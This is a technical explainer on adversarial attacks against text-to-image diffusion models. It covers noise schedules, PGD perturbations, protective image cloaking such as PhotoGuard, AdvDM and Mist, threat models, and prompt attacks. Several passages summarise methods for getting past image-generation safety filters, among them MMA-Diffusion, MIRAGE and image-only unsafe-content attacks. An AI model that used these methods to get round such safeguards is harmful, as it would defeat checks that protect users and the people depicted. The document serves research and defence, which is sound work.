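# Adversarial attacks on text-to-image diffusion models: images, prompts and timesteps

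## How a text-to-image diffusion model works and where an attack can enter

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt, by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Research on how these models fail usually uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. An adversarial attack on a diffusion model is a small, deliberate change to one of its inputs, computed from the gradients of a model, that makes the output go wrong. The term "attack" does not imply wrongdoing, and many attacks are protective. For example, a photographer or painter may slightly alter a picture before publishing it so that other people's models cannot properly edit it or learn from it.

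*Make the Most of Everything* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists three inputs to such a model, which are an image, a prompt and a timestep, a number that encodes how noisy the current input is. Images and prompts come from outside, so an attacker can alter them. The training script or sampling program sets the timestep, so an attacker doesn't submit one to someone else's model. But attackers do choose the timesteps at which they compute gradients on their own copy of the model. That choice matters because the gradients nearly vanish at high timesteps, as Wang, Tan and colleagues found in *SimAC* (2023).

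### From a photograph to a noisy latent

Diffusion on all the pixels of a 512 by 512 image is slow, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) compress the image first in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Stable Diffusion inherits their design. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the image $x$ into a smaller array of numbers $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, called the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into pixels. Their text-to-image model shrinks height and width by a factor of 8, so a 512 by 512 image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. They tested factors from 1 to 32 and found that training was slow with little compression, that a factor of 32 lost too much of the picture, and that factors from 4 to 16 gave a reasonable balance.

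The encoder and decoder stay fixed after training. The encoder is the first place an attack can enter. It is differentiable, so an attacker can propagate a gradient with respect to the latent back to the pixels. A perturbation can also target the encoder's output alone.

The next step is to add noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version that nearly all later work uses. Applied to a latent, it reads

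$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise of the same shape as the latent, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as $t$ rises. It is the product of $\alpha_s = 1-\beta_s$ over all timesteps $s$ up to $t$, where the $\beta_s$ are small noise variances set by a fixed schedule. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 timesteps, with $\beta$ rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The formula gives the noisy latent at any timestep directly from the clean one, without simulating the steps between. Papers on attacks often write $x_t$ for this noisy latent.

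Working out the numbers for that schedule gives a feel for the scale. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$.

| Timestep | Weight on the image | Weight on the noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.085 |
| 900 | 0.017 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

The input is equal parts image and noise at about $t = 260$ and mostly noise above that, which is nearly three quarters of the range. The numbers differ for models with other noise schedules, but the ratio of image to noise falls as $t$ increases in all of them.

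### What the denoiser learns

The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ is the large network at the centre of the model. In the Stable Diffusion versions that most attack papers use it is a U-Net, which shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then expands it again; many later models put a transformer in its place. It takes the noisy latent, the timestep and an encoded prompt $c$, and outputs a guess at the noise. Training minimizes the noise-prediction loss:

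$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Each training step picks an image, draws a timestep $t$ uniformly at random, mixes in randomly drawn noise and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to improve the network's guess of that noise. The network uses the same weights at every timestep and receives $t$ as a vector.

It is easy to suppose that the network predicts only the sliver of noise that the last step added. In fact, as *Generative Models* (2026) spells out, it predicts all the noise that has gone in since the clean image. Its output therefore implies a guess at the clean latent, which follows from rearranging the noising equation:

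$$\hat z = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats predicting the noise and predicting the clean image as equivalent, and *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that minimizing the error in one minimizes the error in the other. Subtracting the true latent from $\hat z$ gives the exchange rate:

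$$\|\hat z - z\|^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2 .$$

So at a fixed timestep, raising the noise-prediction loss also worsens the model's estimate of the clean picture. The factor linking the two errors is one over the signal-to-noise ratio, about 0.11 at $t=100$ and about 3,600 at $t=900$. The loss omits this factor and weights noise error equally at every timestep. Ho and colleagues had derived a loss with timestep-dependent weights, but dropped the weights because the pictures were better without them. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the distance between generated and real images (FID, lower is better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

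To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeats one update from the highest timestep down:

$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t n ,$$

where $n$ is a little new noise, omitted at the last step. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels. That takes 1,000 calls to the denoiser. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe the common shortcut, DDIM, which computes the guess $\hat z$ and mixes it with the predicted noise again at a lower noise level. That level need not be the adjacent one, so the sampler can skip steps at some cost in quality.

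An attacker would ideally differentiate the finished picture with respect to the input, but the chain of steps makes this difficult. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, considered it impossible because the chain has many steps and each involves chance. They instead attacked the training loss at one randomly drawn timestep, so each gradient needs only one call to the denoiser.

### How the prompt enters the denoiser

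*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes how a prompt is converted before it reaches the denoiser. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and replaces each with its index in a fixed dictionary. A lookup table replaces each index with a vector, called its embedding. A text encoder, which is a transformer, then processes the embeddings together, so the vector for "bank" can depend on whether "river" is nearby. The result is a matrix with one row for each token.

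This matrix acts on the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. In the form that Rombach and colleagues use,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V ,$$

where the queries $Q$ come from the denoiser's image features, one row for each position in the grid, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text matrix. Each position compares its query with the key of every token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Suppose the prompt is "a dog on a beach". A position near the bottom of the picture might put a weight of 0.7 on "beach" and 0.2 on "dog", and what flows into that position is then mostly the value vector for "beach".

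Self-attention uses the same formula as cross-attention, but the queries, keys and values all come from the image features, so the prompt affects this layer only indirectly. Each position draws on every other position, which helps the two eyes of a face come out the same colour. Ho and colleagues applied self-attention on a 16 by 16 grid, giving 256 positions and 65,536 pairwise weights. An attack can therefore try to damage the link between words and picture by targeting cross-attention, or the coherence of the picture itself by targeting self-attention.

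The kind of attack possible on a prompt depends on whether the attacker changes its token indices or the embedding vectors looked up from them. Token indices are discrete, so a gradient step can't move partway from "dog" to "cat". An attacker who wants a prompt that a person can type therefore has to search over words or characters. The embedding vectors are continuous, so gradients can be used to change them directly, but the resulting vector may not match any text.

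### Three ways an outside image gets in

Generating an image from a prompt alone requires no input image, so a protective perturbation cannot affect it. Three other uses of the model involve someone's picture, and they expose the perturbation to very different conditions.

Editing is the simplest of them. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to an input picture up to an intermediate time $t_0$, a fraction of the full schedule, and then denoises from there. Its models took no prompt, but a text-to-image model can follow the same procedure with a prompt steering the result. A larger $t_0$ made the output more realistic and less faithful to the input, and values from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs. The picture enters only at the start. At $t_0 = 0.5$ on the schedule above, the latent is multiplied by 0.28, along with any perturbation it carries. The denoiser never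 runs at timesteps above $t_0$, so the effect a perturbation would have at those timesteps doesn't matter to the edit.

Some models instead receive an image, without added noise, at every denoising step. Rombach and colleagues trained models for super-resolution (enlarging a small image) and inpainting (filling in a masked region) by attaching the supplied image to the noisy latent as extra input channels. A perturbation in the supplied image therefore reaches every step at full strength. In their super-resolution model, the small image bypasses the encoder and goes directly into the denoiser, so a perturbation aimed at the encoder would have no encoder to act on.

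The remaining use is customization, in which someone teaches a model a new person, object or style from a few pictures. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, fine-tune the whole model on three to five images, each captioned with a rare identifier and a class noun, such as "a [V] dog". Fine-tuning on so few pictures tends to make the model forget what other dogs look like, so they add a second term to the loss:

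$$L_{db} = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'}, t', c_{pr})\|^2 .$$

The second term uses images $z'$ that the original model generated for the plain class prompt $c_{pr}$, "a dog". About 1,000 training steps are enough, which took about five minutes on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

Two other methods train fewer numbers and change less of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first for language models, and users of image models soon combined it with DreamBooth. It freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a thickness (rank) of 4, it trains 6,144 numbers, compared with 589,824 in full fine-tuning. The second method, Textual Inversion (Gal and colleagues), freezes the entire model and learns a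 single new word embedding, again from three to five pictures. It captures the subject less closely than DreamBooth does. On a measure of likeness for which real photographs scored 0.774, Ruiz and colleagues reported 0.668 for DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion and 0.569 for Textual Inversion.

All three methods minimize the noise-prediction loss, and the training script draws a new timestep and new noise at every step, so a perturbation meant to spoil customization has to work across all noise levels. With DreamBooth and LoRA, it also has to keep working as training on the perturbed pictures changes the weights. The person protecting the pictures cannot know the final values of those weights.

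### Computing a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$ that looks the same as $x$ to a person but makes a model fail. To keep it looking the same, the attacker limits $\delta$ to a perturbation budget $\eta$, usually the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. An attack on an image classifier aims for a wrong label, but a diffusion model assigns no label, so the attacker usually tries to make the noise-prediction loss as large as possible within the budget. A targeted attack instead pulls the output towards a target the attacker chose.

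The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits to Madry and colleagues. Where an older method took one large step, PGD takes many small ones, often from a random starting point:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\eta}\Big(x^{k} + a\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(x^{k})\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether to brighten or darken that value to raise the loss. The step size is $a$, and $\Pi_\eta$ clips every value back into the budget around the original. The index $k$ counts attack iterations. Some papers use $t$ for both this count and the noise level, which are unrelated.

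With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 can move anywhere between 112 and 128. If the gradient is positive four times in a row, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth positive gradient would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 126. For a pixel that starts at 3, the lower limit is 0 because pixel values cannot be negative. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so entries of 0.9 and 0.0001 both move their pixels by 2.

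The size of a budget depends on the pixel scale, so it is worth checking which scale is used. Le and colleagues use a budget of 0.05 and a step of 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is 12.75/255. Diffusion code often rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.05 is only about 6.4/255.

To attack a diffusion model, the gradient must be backpropagated from the loss to the pixels through the denoiser, the noising equation (which multiplies it by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$) and the encoder. This requires full access to the model's structure and weights, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists among the assumptions of PGD. An attacker without the target's weights computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and relies on it also working on the target. Because the timestep and noise are random, each gradient is only a sample-based estimate of the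 gradient of the average loss.

Customization and attack use the same loss. What differs is which numbers move, and in which direction.

| What moves | Loss goes | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | down | Training, DreamBooth |
| Small correction matrices | down | LoRA |
| One word embedding | down | Textual Inversion |
| Pixels, within a budget | up | Untargeted image-level attack |
| The encoded prompt | up | Adversarial prompt vector |

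The last row shows the method of Tang and colleagues, who do not limit how much the prompt vector can change because nobody has to look at it.

### Scoring the damage

A higher loss is only a means to an end, so researchers score the pictures that the attacked model produces. Five measures recur:

- The face detection failure rate (FDFR) is the share of generated images in which a face detector finds no face; higher means a stronger attack.
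- Identity score matching (ISM) is the similarity between the faces that the detector does find and the real person's clean photographs, as a face-recognition network measures it; lower means a stronger attack.
- The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of neural-network features across a set of generated images and a set of real ones; higher means a stronger attack.
- LPIPS is a distance between two images, based on neural-network features, that approximates how different they look to people; between the edit of a clean picture and the same edit of its perturbed copy, higher means a stronger attack.
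- BRISQUE rates a single image, with nothing to compare it to, by how far its pixel statistics stray from those of natural photographs; higher means worse quality and so a stronger attack.

Le and colleagues, who introduced FDFR and ISM for this purpose, describe ISM as a cosine distance, but their numbers only make sense as a similarity, because ISM drops from 0.63 without protection to 0.33 with it. ISM also leaves out every image without a detectable face, so when FDFR is near 1, ISM is calculated from very few images.

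LPIPS can also compare the original photograph with its protected copy to measure how visible the perturbation is. Here, unlike in its first use, a low value is good. Le and colleagues found that a larger perturbation budget strengthened the protection but made the perturbation more visible. Raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.05 to 0.15 increased FDFR from 0.08 to 0.63 to 0.80, and the LPIPS of the protected photographs from 0.01 to 0.21 to 0.50.

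BRISQUE needs the most careful interpretation. In one test, Le and colleagues blurred the protected photographs before running DreamBooth on them. With the strongest blur, FDFR fell to 0.07, the same as without any protection, and ISM rose back to 0.59. The person was recognizable again, but BRISQUE was 40.67, higher than the 36.42 measured without the blur. Le and colleagues took the high BRISQUE scores in these tests as a sign that the defence held up reasonably well. More likely, the scores were high because a model trained on blurred photographs produces blurred faces. They did not run the same blur on unprotected photographs, which would have settled the question.

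## Setting the threat model, and why image and prompt attacks were studied apart

A threat model specifies who can change which input, what each party knows, and which outcome counts as success. The same perturbation can succeed under one threat model and fail under another, so anyone building or judging an attack should write down the threat model before computing gradients.

The word "attacker" is confusing in this setting. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls the owner of the pictures the defender, and the person who fine-tunes a model on them without permission the attacker. But the owner is the one who runs the adversarial attack in the technical sense. Calling the owner the protector and the person who fine-tunes the model the customizer avoids the confusion.

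### The checklist

The table gives a threat model for each of two people, one who perturbs portraits before posting them and one who types prompts into a text-to-image model to find out where it fails.

| | Portrait owner (protector) | Prompt tester |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Perturbs it once; others may then blur or purify it | Supplies none; generation starts from random noise |
| Prompt | Somebody else writes it later | Writes it, as text |
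| Timesteps | Chooses where to compute gradients; the customizer's software chooses the rest | The sampler fixes them |
| Weights | Knows a surrogate; fine-tuning changes the real ones | Fixed, and either open or hidden behind an interface |
| Order of moves | First, with no feedback | Last, with as many tries as the budget allows |
| Limit on the change | Visibility of the perturbation | Number of characters or words, or none |
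| Success | Later pictures are unusable or show someone else | The picture departs from the request, or a safeguard fails |

The difference is easier to see in symbols. The owner faces roughly

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{u\sim U}\big[\text{damage}(x+\delta,\,u)\big],$$

where $u$ bundles everything the customizer will decide later (the prompt, the starting weights, any cleaning of the image) and $U$ is the owner's guess about those decisions. The tester faces

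$$\max_{p\in P}\ \mathbb{E}_{n}\big[\text{damage}(p,\,\theta,\,n)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of allowed prompts, $\theta$ the fixed weights and $n$ the sampler's random noise. The tester can estimate this average by generating pictures and looking at them. The owner never gets to observe $u$, so the protection is only as good as the guess.

Le and colleagues define settings that differ mainly in how much the owner has to guess. In the "convenient" setting, the owner knows the starting model, the training prompt and the keyword that will stand for the person. In the "adverse" settings, one of these is unknown, and in the "uncontrolled" setting, the customizer also has some clean photographs. They argued that the convenient setting was realistic because people tend to keep the default prompt and keyword in DreamBooth's code, and because Stable Diffusion was then the only good open model.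 The first reason may still hold, but the second is out of date because other open model families, such as Kandinsky, now exist.

Researchers often describe each party's knowledge as "white-box", "gray-box" or "black-box", but they use these labels inconsistently, so it is safer to say which weights the attacker reads. For Truong and colleagues, a gray-box attacker can read the denoiser's intermediate outputs but not its weights. Le and colleagues use the same term for a protector who has full access to a surrogate but doesn't know which model, keyword or prompt the customizer will use. Researchers also disagree on how to label an attack that Zhuang and colleagues published in 2023, which appends five characters to a prompt and needs only the model's text encoder. Truong and colleagues call it white-box, as do Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image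 Diffusion Models*. Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, calls it black-box, while conceding that the text encoder is part of the diffusion model.

Peng and colleagues define effectiveness as the score of a model customized on clean pictures minus the score of one customized on protected pictures. The ISM values that Le and colleagues reported give an effectiveness of 0.63 − 0.33 = 0.30. Peng and colleagues then define a "robustness score" as the drop in effectiveness once someone processes the protected pictures. After the strongest blur, ISM was 0.59, so effectiveness falls to 0.04 and the robustness score is 0.26. A high robustness score therefore means the protection is fragile. The effectiveness score changes sign for measures that rise with the damage, such as FDFR.

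### A portrait owner who cannot see the prompt

Suppose the owner perturbs every photograph before posting it and keeps the originals private. Somebody downloads four of the perturbed photographs, runs DreamBooth on them and types prompts that the owner never sees. Le and colleagues count the defence as successful if the generated pictures are very poor, show no recognizable person, or show the wrong person.

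These criteria can conflict. In one test, Le and colleagues built the perturbation for the training prompt "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is the keyword, but the customizer trained with "a dslr portrait of sks person". When asked for "a photo of sks person", the customized model drew a detectable face 93% of the time, exactly as often as with no protection. But ISM, which compares identities, was 0.15, even lower than the 0.33 for matching prompts. By that measure the protection worked, even though it didn't reduce the number of detectable faces. However, the mismatch itself may explain some of the low ISM, since a model trained on one prompt may well draw the person less faithfully under another, and the test included no result for an unprotected model with the same mismatch.

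The owner also has limited control over the images, because older, unprotected photographs may already be online. When two of the four training pictures were unprotected, ISM rose from 0.33 to 0.53. With three unprotected, it reached 0.61, close to the 0.63 measured with no protection. *IMPRESS* (2023) showed that the customizer can also try to purify a protected picture before using it, and the owner can't revise a picture once it is published.

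Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, propose that the organizations that develop diffusion models, rather than individual users, should carry out and support this kind of protection. That would change the "weights" row of the table, since a developer knows its own model, but the developer still would not know what prompt comes next.

### A tester who supplies no image

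The tester's position is easier in nearly every respect, because the weights don't change, the model receives the prompt as typed, and a failed attempt uses only one generation.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish robustness from safety. Robustness means that the picture keeps its meaning when the wording varies, and safety means that people cannot use the model to make malicious images. Their "untargeted" attacks make a small change to an ordinary prompt so that the picture shows something else. Their "targeted" attacks try to get past safeguards. This is narrower than the usual sense, which covers any attack that aims for a chosen output.

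A model can draw a bad picture from a good prompt by chance, so a tester should compare many pictures from the altered prompt with many from the original.

The sampler also amplifies the prompt. During generation, Stable Diffusion computes one noise prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and extrapolates from the second through the first:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big),\qquad w>1.$$

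The guidance formula multiplies any change that a new prompt makes to the conditional prediction by the guidance scale $w$ at every step. The noise-prediction loss does not include $w$. For the portrait owner, $w$ is one more unknown in $u$.

The tester's adversarial prompt must be written in words, because the application accepts typed text, not prompt vectors. The owner does not have this restriction and can use an adversarial prompt vector during the computation, because only the picture leaves the owner's machine.

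### Do the reasons for the separation hold up?

The best explanation for why image and prompt attacks were studied separately is that they usually serve opposite parties. Gu groups them this way, with prompt attacks under "for Bad" and protective image noise under "for Good". A protector cannot supply the prompt, so for years protectors had little reason to design one.

The rule has exceptions. Developers can use prompt attacks to find faults in their own models, and hostile users can use image attacks. *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (Wang, Ge and Wang, 2025) considers an editing application that fixes a harmless prompt, and shows that a user can still produce unsafe pictures by altering only the image. The paper presents this as the first attack to manipulate outputs through images alone, which is too broad because Salman and colleagues had done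 so two years earlier to protect photographs. A claim to be the first to produce unsafe content under a fixed prompt would be easier to defend.

A second explanation is that pixels are continuous and words are discrete. This is true of the inputs people deliver, and it explains why some prompt attackers use genetic algorithms or reinforcement learning where image attackers use PGD. But it is only a partial explanation. Zhang and colleagues report that nine of the seventeen automated prompt attacks they review also use PGD, and a protector never has to deliver a prompt, so the discreteness of words is no obstacle to them.

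The computation needed for the gradient is a more likely reason that image and prompt attacks were studied apart. A prompt attack can compute its loss from the text encoder's output alone, because all the denoiser's information about the prompt comes from there. Zhang and colleagues rank similarity between embeddings as the easiest objective to optimize, a loss on the denoiser's output as harder, and a classifier's output on the finished image as hardest. In the attacks that Truong and colleagues tabulate, the loss involves the predicted noise in four of eight image attacks but only one of nine prompt attacks.

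An image attack can also stop early, at the image encoder. Salman and colleagues built one attack that did this and another that went through the denoiser. The encoder attack spoiled the edit, but the model still followed the prompt. To make the model ignore the prompt, they had to backpropagate through the denoiser, and because the full chain of steps exceeded the memory of a 40 GB graphics processor, they used only a few steps. The asymmetry between image and prompt attacks is therefore real, but it depends on how much damage the attacker wants. It also meant that many prompt attackers never used the noise-prediction loss, which would have been the obvious link to work on images.

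Image and prompt researchers use different metrics, which seem to be more a result of the split than a cause. Image researchers measure how visible the perturbation is and how much later pictures deteriorate. Prompt researchers often measure similarity in CLIP, a model that places text and pictures in a common space, or the share of outputs that a classifier flags. But the choice of metric depends on the attack's goal rather than on whether it alters images or prompts. Wang, Ge and Wang alter only images and report the share of flagged outputs, while Salman and colleagues use CLIP to check whether edits of protected pictures still match their prompts. Without a shared measure, it is hard to tell whether adding one kind of attack to the other helps.

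### How the 2024 surveys drew the line

Zhang and colleagues' title refers to attacks on text-to-image diffusion models in general, but their framework consists of a victim model and a prompt. They sort attacks by aim, by the attacker's knowledge, and by whether the change affects characters, words or whole sentences, which leaves no category for perturbed images. The survey by Peng and colleagues covers nearly the opposite. All sixteen methods it lists perturb images, and it sorts them by the part of the model they target and by the later use they are meant to disrupt.

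Gu covers both image and prompt attacks under separate headings, as do Truong and colleagues. Truong and colleagues classify each attack by the input it perturbs: four attacks on input images, nine on text prompts and four on fine-tuning images. This works well except when an attack changes two inputs. For example, they list MMA-Diffusion under text prompts, but Wang, Ge and Wang point out that it also alters the input image to get past a check on the output.

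Some image-level attacks before DADiff already took the prompt into account. Salman and colleagues' stronger attack ran through the prompt conditioning. Peng and colleagues describe a 2024 method, Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation, that computes the image perturbation over a distribution of likely prompts, which widens $U$ in the notation above. These methods treated the prompt as given or uncertain and did not optimize it to make the denoiser fail. In March 2025, Tang and colleagues wrote that image-level attacks "have yet to establish a connection" with prompt-level ones. That is too strong if taken literally, but correct if it means that the image-level attacks lacked an adversarial prompt. Tang and colleagues' method, DADiff, was an attempt to fill that gap.

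### Three meanings of "joint"

People use "joint" or "multi-modal" for procedures that have different outputs and suit different parties. The quickest way to tell these procedures apart is by what the attacker delivers at the end.

In a prompt-assisted image attack, the attacker supplies only an image but uses gradients with respect to the prompt to craft it. DADiff, for example, finds an adversarial prompt vector that then guides the image perturbation. The portrait owner can do this with a surrogate model, without knowing the customizer's prompt, but whether the perturbation still works with a different prompt has to be tested.

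An image-assisted prompt attack uses a picture or its features to guide the choice of prompt, but produces only text. For example, the attacker can adjust the prompt until the model denoises a chosen target picture well. The guiding picture never reaches the system under test, so the attack suits a tester who supplies no image. The attacker does need a way to score prompts against the picture, and scoring them with the noise-prediction loss requires access to the weights of the model or of a surrogate.

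A two-input attack alters both the picture and the prompt, as MMA-Diffusion can when the model is editing an image. Only someone who supplies both inputs can carry it out, such as a user of an open-ended editing service or a tester acting as one. The portrait owner can't, and neither can a tester of a system that accepts only text.

Wang, Ge and Wang's Prompt-Restricted Multi-modal Attack fits none of these descriptions, despite the word "multi-modal" in its name. The model under attack takes both an image and a prompt, but the attacker changes only the image, optimizing it against a fixed prompt.

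## Building a perturbation for an image that will be edited

Someone who wants to make a photograph hard to edit must first decide what the perturbation should damage. An edit passes the picture through the encoder, the noising equation, repeated calls to the denoiser, and the decoder, and the protector can compute a loss at any of these points. An earlier loss takes less compute to differentiate, but a later one is closer to the finished edit, which is what the protector cares about. Most methods move the latent towards a chosen target (an encoder attack), raise the noise-prediction loss (a denoiser attack), or combine the two.

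Both need gradients from a surrogate model with open weights. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes this as a serious limitation against closed commercial editors such as GPT-Image. Its own perturbations target the service's safety filter rather than the generative model, and make the filter refuse the image with success rates above 88%.

### Moving the latent towards a target

Later papers use the name PhotoGuard for the two attacks by Salman and colleagues, a cheap one on the encoder and an expensive one through the denoiser. The encoder attack solves

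$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\eta}\ \big\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{targ}}\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $z_{\text{targ}}$ is the latent of an unrelated image, such as a plain gray one. Each PGD step encodes the current picture, measures the squared distance to the target latent, and moves every pixel value against the sign of the gradient. The denoiser, the prompt and the timestep do not appear in the loss, so the protector does not have to guess any of them. If the optimization goes well, a person still sees the photograph, but the editor starts from a latent much like that of the gray image.

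Salman and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, a step size of 2/255 and 200 steps. Their published pseudocode needs a correction. At every iteration it subtracts the whole accumulated perturbation from the already perturbed image, so the total change can exceed the budget. Subtracting the perturbation from the original image instead gives ordinary PGD.

### Attacking the whole edit, and why it needs so much memory

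The expensive version, the diffusion attack, replaces the encoder in this formula with the entire editing procedure $f$, and the target latent with a target picture:

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\eta}\ \big\|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{targ}}\big\|_2^2 .$$

This loss measures the finished edit directly, but computing its gradient requires backpropagating through every denoising step. Backpropagation stores each layer's intermediate values until the backward pass has used them. An edit runs the same denoiser repeatedly on different inputs, so each call needs its own stored values, and memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. Salman and colleagues sampled with 100 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. Guidance needs two noise predictions per step, so a full gradient could run through as many as 200 denoiser evaluations, and PGD would need such a gradient at each of its 200 iterations.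 They instead backpropagated through only a few steps, which gives an approximate gradient for the edit they wanted to spoil.

The approximation still did better than the encoder attack. Salman and colleagues made 60 edits and compared each edit of a protected picture with the same edit of the original. They used uniform random noise of the same strength as a baseline. SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, equals 1 for identical images.

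| Perturbation | FID (higher is stronger) | SSIM (lower is stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.57 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

For each picture, they first searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the original, then reused that seed on the protected copy. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but it doesn't measure how well the protection works against someone who tries many seeds on the protected picture and keeps the best result.

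The diffusion attack also requires the protector to fix a prompt and an editing procedure in advance, since both are part of $f$. *SPIN* (2026) avoids the long chain by estimating the clean latent in a single step from an intermediate denoising state, much like the estimate $\hat z$ given earlier. It also optimizes over a neighbourhood of random states, so the perturbation depends less on one run and works for more editing instructions.

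### Attacking one noise prediction at a time

AdvDM, the method of Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, needs only one denoiser call per gradient. They start from a definition: an adversarial example for a diffusion model is the picture within the budget to which the model assigns the lowest probability,

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\ p_\theta(x+\delta).$$

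Computing $p_\theta(x)$ directly is intractable because it requires integrating over every sequence of noisy latents that could lead to the image. Diffusion training therefore minimizes an upper bound on $-\log p_\theta(x)$, which simplifies to the noise-prediction loss. Liang and colleagues maximize this bound, estimating it with randomly sampled timesteps and noise.

The derivation does not prove that a high loss means the picture has become improbable, because the loss is only an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. Training works because lowering the bound forces the negative log-likelihood down too, but raising the bound does not guarantee that the negative log-likelihood rises, so the case for AdvDM rests on experiments.

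One iteration takes the original picture $x$ and the current version $x^k$, and goes as follows:

1. Encode the current picture: $z = \mathcal{E}(x^k)$.
2. Draw a timestep $t$ uniformly at random and fresh noise $\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)$.
3. Compute the noisy latent: $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$.
4. Run the denoiser and compute the loss: $L = \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) - \epsilon\|_2^2$.
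5. Backpropagate through the denoiser, the noising equation and the encoder to get $g = \nabla_{x^k}L$.
6. Step and clip: $x^{k+1} = \Pi_\eta\big(x^k + a\cdot\text{sign}(g)\big)$.

Liang and colleagues used $a = 1/255$, $\eta = 8/255$ and 40 iterations. They call the iterations "sampling steps", which is easy to confuse with the denoising steps of a sampler. Step 4 of their printed algorithm compares the prediction with the fully noised latent, but later papers compare it with $\epsilon$, as in the loss above. The formula leaves out the prompt, but a text-to-image denoiser needs one, so the protector has to supply a generic caption or an empty prompt.

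Liang and colleagues show only example pictures for ordinary editing, and their numbers come from Textual Inversion. On photographs of airplanes, 10 iterations gave an FID of 122.9 and took 1.8 seconds per picture, 40 gave 186.05 in 6.3 seconds, and 1,000 gave 211.88 in 167 seconds. The perturbation budget mattered more than the number of iterations. At 2/255 the FID was 54.49, close to the 54.03 with no attack, and at 4/255 it was 116.79.

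A later variant, *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025), compares the denoiser's noise prediction for the protected picture with its prediction for the original. It maximizes the distance between the two at selected timesteps, so errors that the denoiser would make on the original anyway don't count towards the loss. If both predictions use the same noise, however, the distance and its gradient are exactly zero before PGD's first step, so PGD needs a random starting point or a second loss term.

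### Adding the two losses together

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combined the encoder attack with AdvDM. The perturbation maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\,w\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|_2^2 \;-\; \|\mathcal{E}(y) - \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\|_2\Big],$$

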